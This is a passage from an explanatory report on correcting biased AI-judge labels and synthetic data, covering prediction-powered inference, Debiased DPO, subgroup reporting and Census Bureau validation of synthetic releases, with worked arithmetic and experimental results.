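The team also treated 19,285 patients from a large stroke trial as a population and repeatedly drew samples of 500. The true difference in the risk of death between patients with and without aspirin was 0.9 percentage points. The interval from ordinary synthetic data missed this figure in 7 of the first 15 repetitions, but in none of them after the shift. Fifteen repetitions are only an illustration, and the team changed the generator settings for this example because the original ones gave biased estimates.

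The main drawback is that the hospital has to know which analysis people will run. Keret and Shojaie (2025), in *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression*, avoid this for some common regressions. The hospital multiplies every pair of columns in the real table, adds up each pair's products, and publishes the totals with the synthetic data. An analyst can use these totals to calculate the exact linear regression that the real data would give. The analyst then uses that regression to predict an outcome for each synthetic patient, and fits a logistic regression to those predictions instead of the synthetic outcomes. In theory and in simulations, the error then shrinks at the normal rate. Keret and Shojaie consider the totals reasonably safe to publish only when the table has far more patients than columns.

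### Correcting an AI judge with 500 human labels

The same kind of correction works for preference labels. Suppose an AI judge prefers a new model's response to the old model's in 62% of 10,000 pairs. The developer draws another 500 pairs at random and has both the judge and people label them. On these pairs, the judge prefers the new response 64% of the time and people prefer it 57% of the time. The judge is 7 points too favourable, so the corrected estimate is

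62% − (64% − 57%) = 55%.

Without the correction, the developer would calculate a 95% interval of 61% to 63% and be confidently wrong.

The precision of the corrected estimate depends mainly on the 500 pairs. If the judge and people disagree on a share d of individual pairs, the typical error is

√(0.62 × 0.38/10,000 + (d − 0.07²)/500).

With d at 15%, the second term is about 12 times as large as the first. The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

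| Pairs labelled only by the judge | Pairs also labelled by people | Disagreement | Typical error, corrected | Typical error, human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 15% | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 15% | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15% | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | 25% | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | 35% | 2.7 points | 2.2 points |

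Doubling the number of human labels helps much more than using a hundred times as many AI labels, which hardly helps. Once the judge disagrees with people on a quarter of pairs, the developer would do better to ignore it and report the 57% from the human labels. Abdel-Azim and colleagues likewise warn that this kind of correction, called prediction-powered inference, can be less precise than real labels alone when the predictor is weak. In Google's early comparison of human and AI labels, the judge disagreed with people on 22% to 31% of pairs, so a judge of that quality would add little or nothing here.

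### Building the correction into training

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the correction to DPO. Their method, Debiased DPO, starts with the ordinary DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs. On the pairs that people have also labelled, it measures how much the loss changes when AI labels replace human ones, and subtracts that difference. If L is the DPO loss for one pair,

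corrected loss = average of L(AI label) over the AI-labelled pairs − average of w × [L(AI label) − L(human label)] over the human-labelled pairs.

The weight w matters when the two sets of responses come from different models. For responses a and b to a prompt x, it is

w = [P(a | x)/Q(a | x)] × [P(b | x)/Q(b | x)],

where P is the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses and Q is the model that wrote the human-labelled ones. A human-labelled pair therefore counts for more if its responses are typical of the AI-labelled set.

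For summaries and dialogue, Xia and colleagues took existing human preference data and imitated a poor AI judge by flipping 40% of the labels at random. For a fifth of the pairs, they also kept the correct label. For film reviews, where the model had to write something positive, GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" labels. The table shows win rates against the starting model for reviews and against reference responses for the other tasks.

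| Task | Starting model | Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO with every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The last row is the most realistic because real judges favour particular kinds of answer, while random flips don't. In that experiment, a small Qwen model was the judge and a much larger one stood in for people, and the two agreed on 62% of pairs. Debiased DPO closed about 60% of the gap between ordinary DPO and training on fully correct labels, compared with about 90% for summaries and dialogue with random flips.

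Xia and colleagues did not compare Debiased DPO with a model trained only on the correct fifth of the labels. The arithmetic above suggests that with a judge that is wrong 40% of the time, that model might have done just as well. Results from their second method, which doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, also suggest that the human labels deserve more weight. When they added it, the win rate for summaries rose from 71.7% to 77.6%, although an AI model again stood in for people.

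### When the weights explode

The experiments hardly tested the weights, because the pairs with correct labels were a random fifth of the full set, so the right weight for every pair was 1.

When the responses come from different models, the weights can become enormous, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If P gives each token a probability only 5% higher than Q does, a 200-token response is 1.05^200, or about 17,000, times as likely under P. A pair of such responses has a weight of about 300 million.

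Even much smaller weights can sharply reduce the effective number of labels, which statisticians calculate as (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights). If 499 pairs have a weight of 1 and one pair has a weight of 100, the effective number of human labels falls from 500 to about 34.

A developer can cap the weights, but this brings back some of the bias. If the human-labelled set contains no responses of a certain kind, no weight can make up for their absence. Xia and colleagues' guarantees assume that the ratios stay within bounds. A developer who can still collect labels can avoid the problem by having people label a random sample of the same pairs that the judge labels.

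### When one correction doesn't fit everyone

Even a correction that is right on average can make the results for a small group worse. Suppose the judge is 8 points too favourable to the new model on 95% of requests, but 12 points too unfavourable on the other 5%. Its average bias is

0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 12 = 7 points.

Subtracting 7 points everywhere reduces the error on common requests from 8 points to 1 but increases it on rare requests from 12 to 19.

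The human sample may not reveal this, since 500 random pairs can easily miss a rare type of request. A larger sample from the same pool of annotators doesn't help if the pool lacks people who would answer differently.

### Bringing back missing categories

With tabular data, the owner can at least see which categories are missing from the synthetic version. Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, restore them automatically. Their software lists every category that appears in a real column but not in the synthetic one. For each missing category, it copies the generator, freezes most of the copy's layers, and trains the remaining layers on real records from that category. The copy generates ten new records, which replace ten records that have the column's most common value. The software repeats this until no category is missing.

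The experiments tested two generators on credit card, census and cardiovascular data. Only TVAE lost any categories, in four columns of the credit data and one column of the census data. The repair restored all of them. The lost categories contained 0.058% and 0.003% of the real records, so average fidelity barely changed and would not have revealed the loss or the repair.

In the census data, 0.003% is one or two people. When a category has fewer than ten real records, the software fills the training set with random records from the rest of the table. The restored records therefore have the category's name but contain very little information about the people in it. They resemble the extra rows for small groups that did not improve predictions in earlier experiments. Yavo and colleagues did not test whether predictions improved for the affected people.

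The repair also misses some losses because the software checks for missing values one column at a time, although the repair is described as covering every combination of categories. If a synthetic census contained some widowed people, some women and some tech support workers, the software would not detect that widowed women in tech support were missing.

A check for lost categories also can't detect rare patients who differ only in their measurements. TVAE and CTGAN lost no categories in the cardiovascular data, but their synthetic patients were spread much more evenly than the real ones, with fewer tight clusters and fewer outliers. Several simple classifiers predicted disease in real patients better after training on this smoother data. Yavo and colleagues still caution that unusual patients may be underrepresented.

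### Reporting results by group

In alignment, a developer can similarly list the kinds of requests users make, check which are missing from the training data, and have a model write examples of those. To find out whether this helped, the developer needs separate results for each kind of request and each group of users, because an overall result can hide a failure in one of them. For example, AI judges have passed a test when compared with all annotators but failed it when compared with Latinx annotators alone.

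Reporting results separately for each group requires many more human labels. If a group makes up 5% of users, 1,000 random comparisons include about 50 from that group, which gives its win rate a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 385 comparisons from the group, or 7,700 for twenty such groups. The developer would have to recruit extra people from small groups, then weight each group by its share of users when calculating the overall result.

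Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If none of twenty groups is affected and each test has a 5% false positive rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to be affected. Retesting that group on a fresh sample can show whether the effect is real.

None of this helps a group that nobody thought to define. A developer might report results by age and by language and still miss a problem that affects only older people writing in their second language. Reading a random sample of cases where people and the judge disagree may suggest new groups to test, but the sample is unlikely to include a very rare group.

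### Checking results against the real data

Statistical agencies can also release imperfect synthetic data and rerun important analyses on the confidential records. The US Census Bureau does this with the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which links a household survey to tax and benefit records. According to the Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*, a researcher downloads four synthetic files and writes a program to analyze them. Once the program runs without errors, staff run it on the confidential records, check that the output doesn't reveal anything about individuals, and send back the results.

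The service is free, takes at least seven working days, and limits how much output each project can have checked. The bureau strongly urges researchers not to publish results without this check.

The check is useful even when the synthetic data are good. *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey* (Freiman, Totty and Dajani) reports that a prototype preserved 90% of statistical conclusions, compared with 94% for the survey's existing public-use file. A researcher with only the synthetic data can't tell which conclusions were not preserved. *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research* (Stanley and Totty) suggests that synthetic data may be good enough for many purposes if a validation system can settle the remaining doubts.

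A new US policy has made the future of such releases uncertain. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order in effect since June 4, governs how the Census Bureau protects privacy in its statistical products. The bureau had used differentially private noise in recent years, including after the 2020 Census (Census Bureau, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026). According to Jarosz, Lee and Dick's *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026), the order bans methods that add noise, and the bureau's leaders interpret the ban as covering most synthetic data.

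Synthetic data may still be used for testing code and for validation, as long as they are not the final product. The SIPP Synthetic Beta seems to fit this exception when researchers use it to prepare programs for the confidential records, but its status is unclear. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the bureau's leaders say they are not discontinuing any products. The bureau must now rely mainly on withholding figures or making them less detailed, so small groups can disappear from official statistics even without synthetic data. Jarosz and colleagues expect the change to affect small and rural areas most.

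### Held-out labels and audits of real use

A developer can similarly check the finished model's answers against human judgments not used in training. Google did this when it had people compare models trained on human labels with models trained on AI labels.

Such a test becomes less reliable if the developer keeps using it to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good models and tests each on 500 human comparisons. Each win rate has a typical error of 2.2 points, so the highest scorer will look about 4 points better than it is. Testing that model on new human comparisons would correct this. As a side effect, the Census Bureau's limit on output stops researchers from repeatedly submitting analyses until one gives the result they want.

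Human labels on stored prompts also can't show how a model behaves with current users. To learn that, a developer has to examine real use, as Anthropic did when it ran a new safety classifier on real traffic without letting it block anything. Such an audit can measure common problems well, but it can miss rare ones. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

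### Deciding which comparisons people should label

In experiments by He and colleagues, keeping real data in every round of training limited the decline in medical text. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe a stricter approach, in which researchers use synthetic data only to choose a method and then apply that method to real data. A poor generator may lead them to choose a less sensitive method, but it can't make the final result invalid. A developer could likewise use AI labels to narrow down many candidate models and human labels to choose among the last few.

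A limited number of human labels gives more precision if people label a larger share of the pairs on which the judge is unreliable. Suppose the judge gives high-confidence verdicts on 8,000 of 10,000 pairs, and people disagree with 5% of them. Its verdicts on the other 2,000 are low-confidence, and people disagree with 40% of those. If the disagreements are equally common in both directions, 500 human labels, with 300 on high-confidence pairs and 200 on low-confidence ones, give the same precision as about 640 on randomly chosen pairs.

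The simple correction no longer works with labels chosen this way because, as Abdel-Azim and colleagues point out, it requires the labelled cases to be a completely random selection. In the example, the unsure pairs make up 20% of all pairs but 40% of the human labels. The developer therefore has to count each human label on a confident pair as about 27 pairs and each label on an unsure pair as 10.

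Using all 500 human labels on the unsure pairs would leave the judge's confident errors unchecked. If the judge's disagreements with people on the confident pairs all favoured the new model, the overall result would be too high by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, and no human label would reveal it. So some random checking of confident pairs is always necessary. Xia and colleagues leave the question of how to choose pairs for human labelling to future work.

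### When human answers can't be the standard

All of these methods treat the human label as correct. Real records are the right standard for a synthetic hospital table, because the aim is to reproduce them. In alignment, though, the AI judge may be more accurate than the human labeler. CriticGPT, for example, found more inserted bugs than paid reviewers did.

Suppose a judge picks the better of two programs 90% of the time, people do 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 26% of pairs, and the judge is right in 69% of those cases. Debiased DPO would treat every disagreement as the judge's error, so it would mostly push the model in the wrong direction. For code and mathematics, a developer can often use tests or proofs as the standard instead of human judgments.

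Questions about values have no such test, and the majority verdict can depend on which annotators a developer includes. A developer can correct an AI judge to match any set of annotators, but the correction doesn't help the developer choose which set to use.
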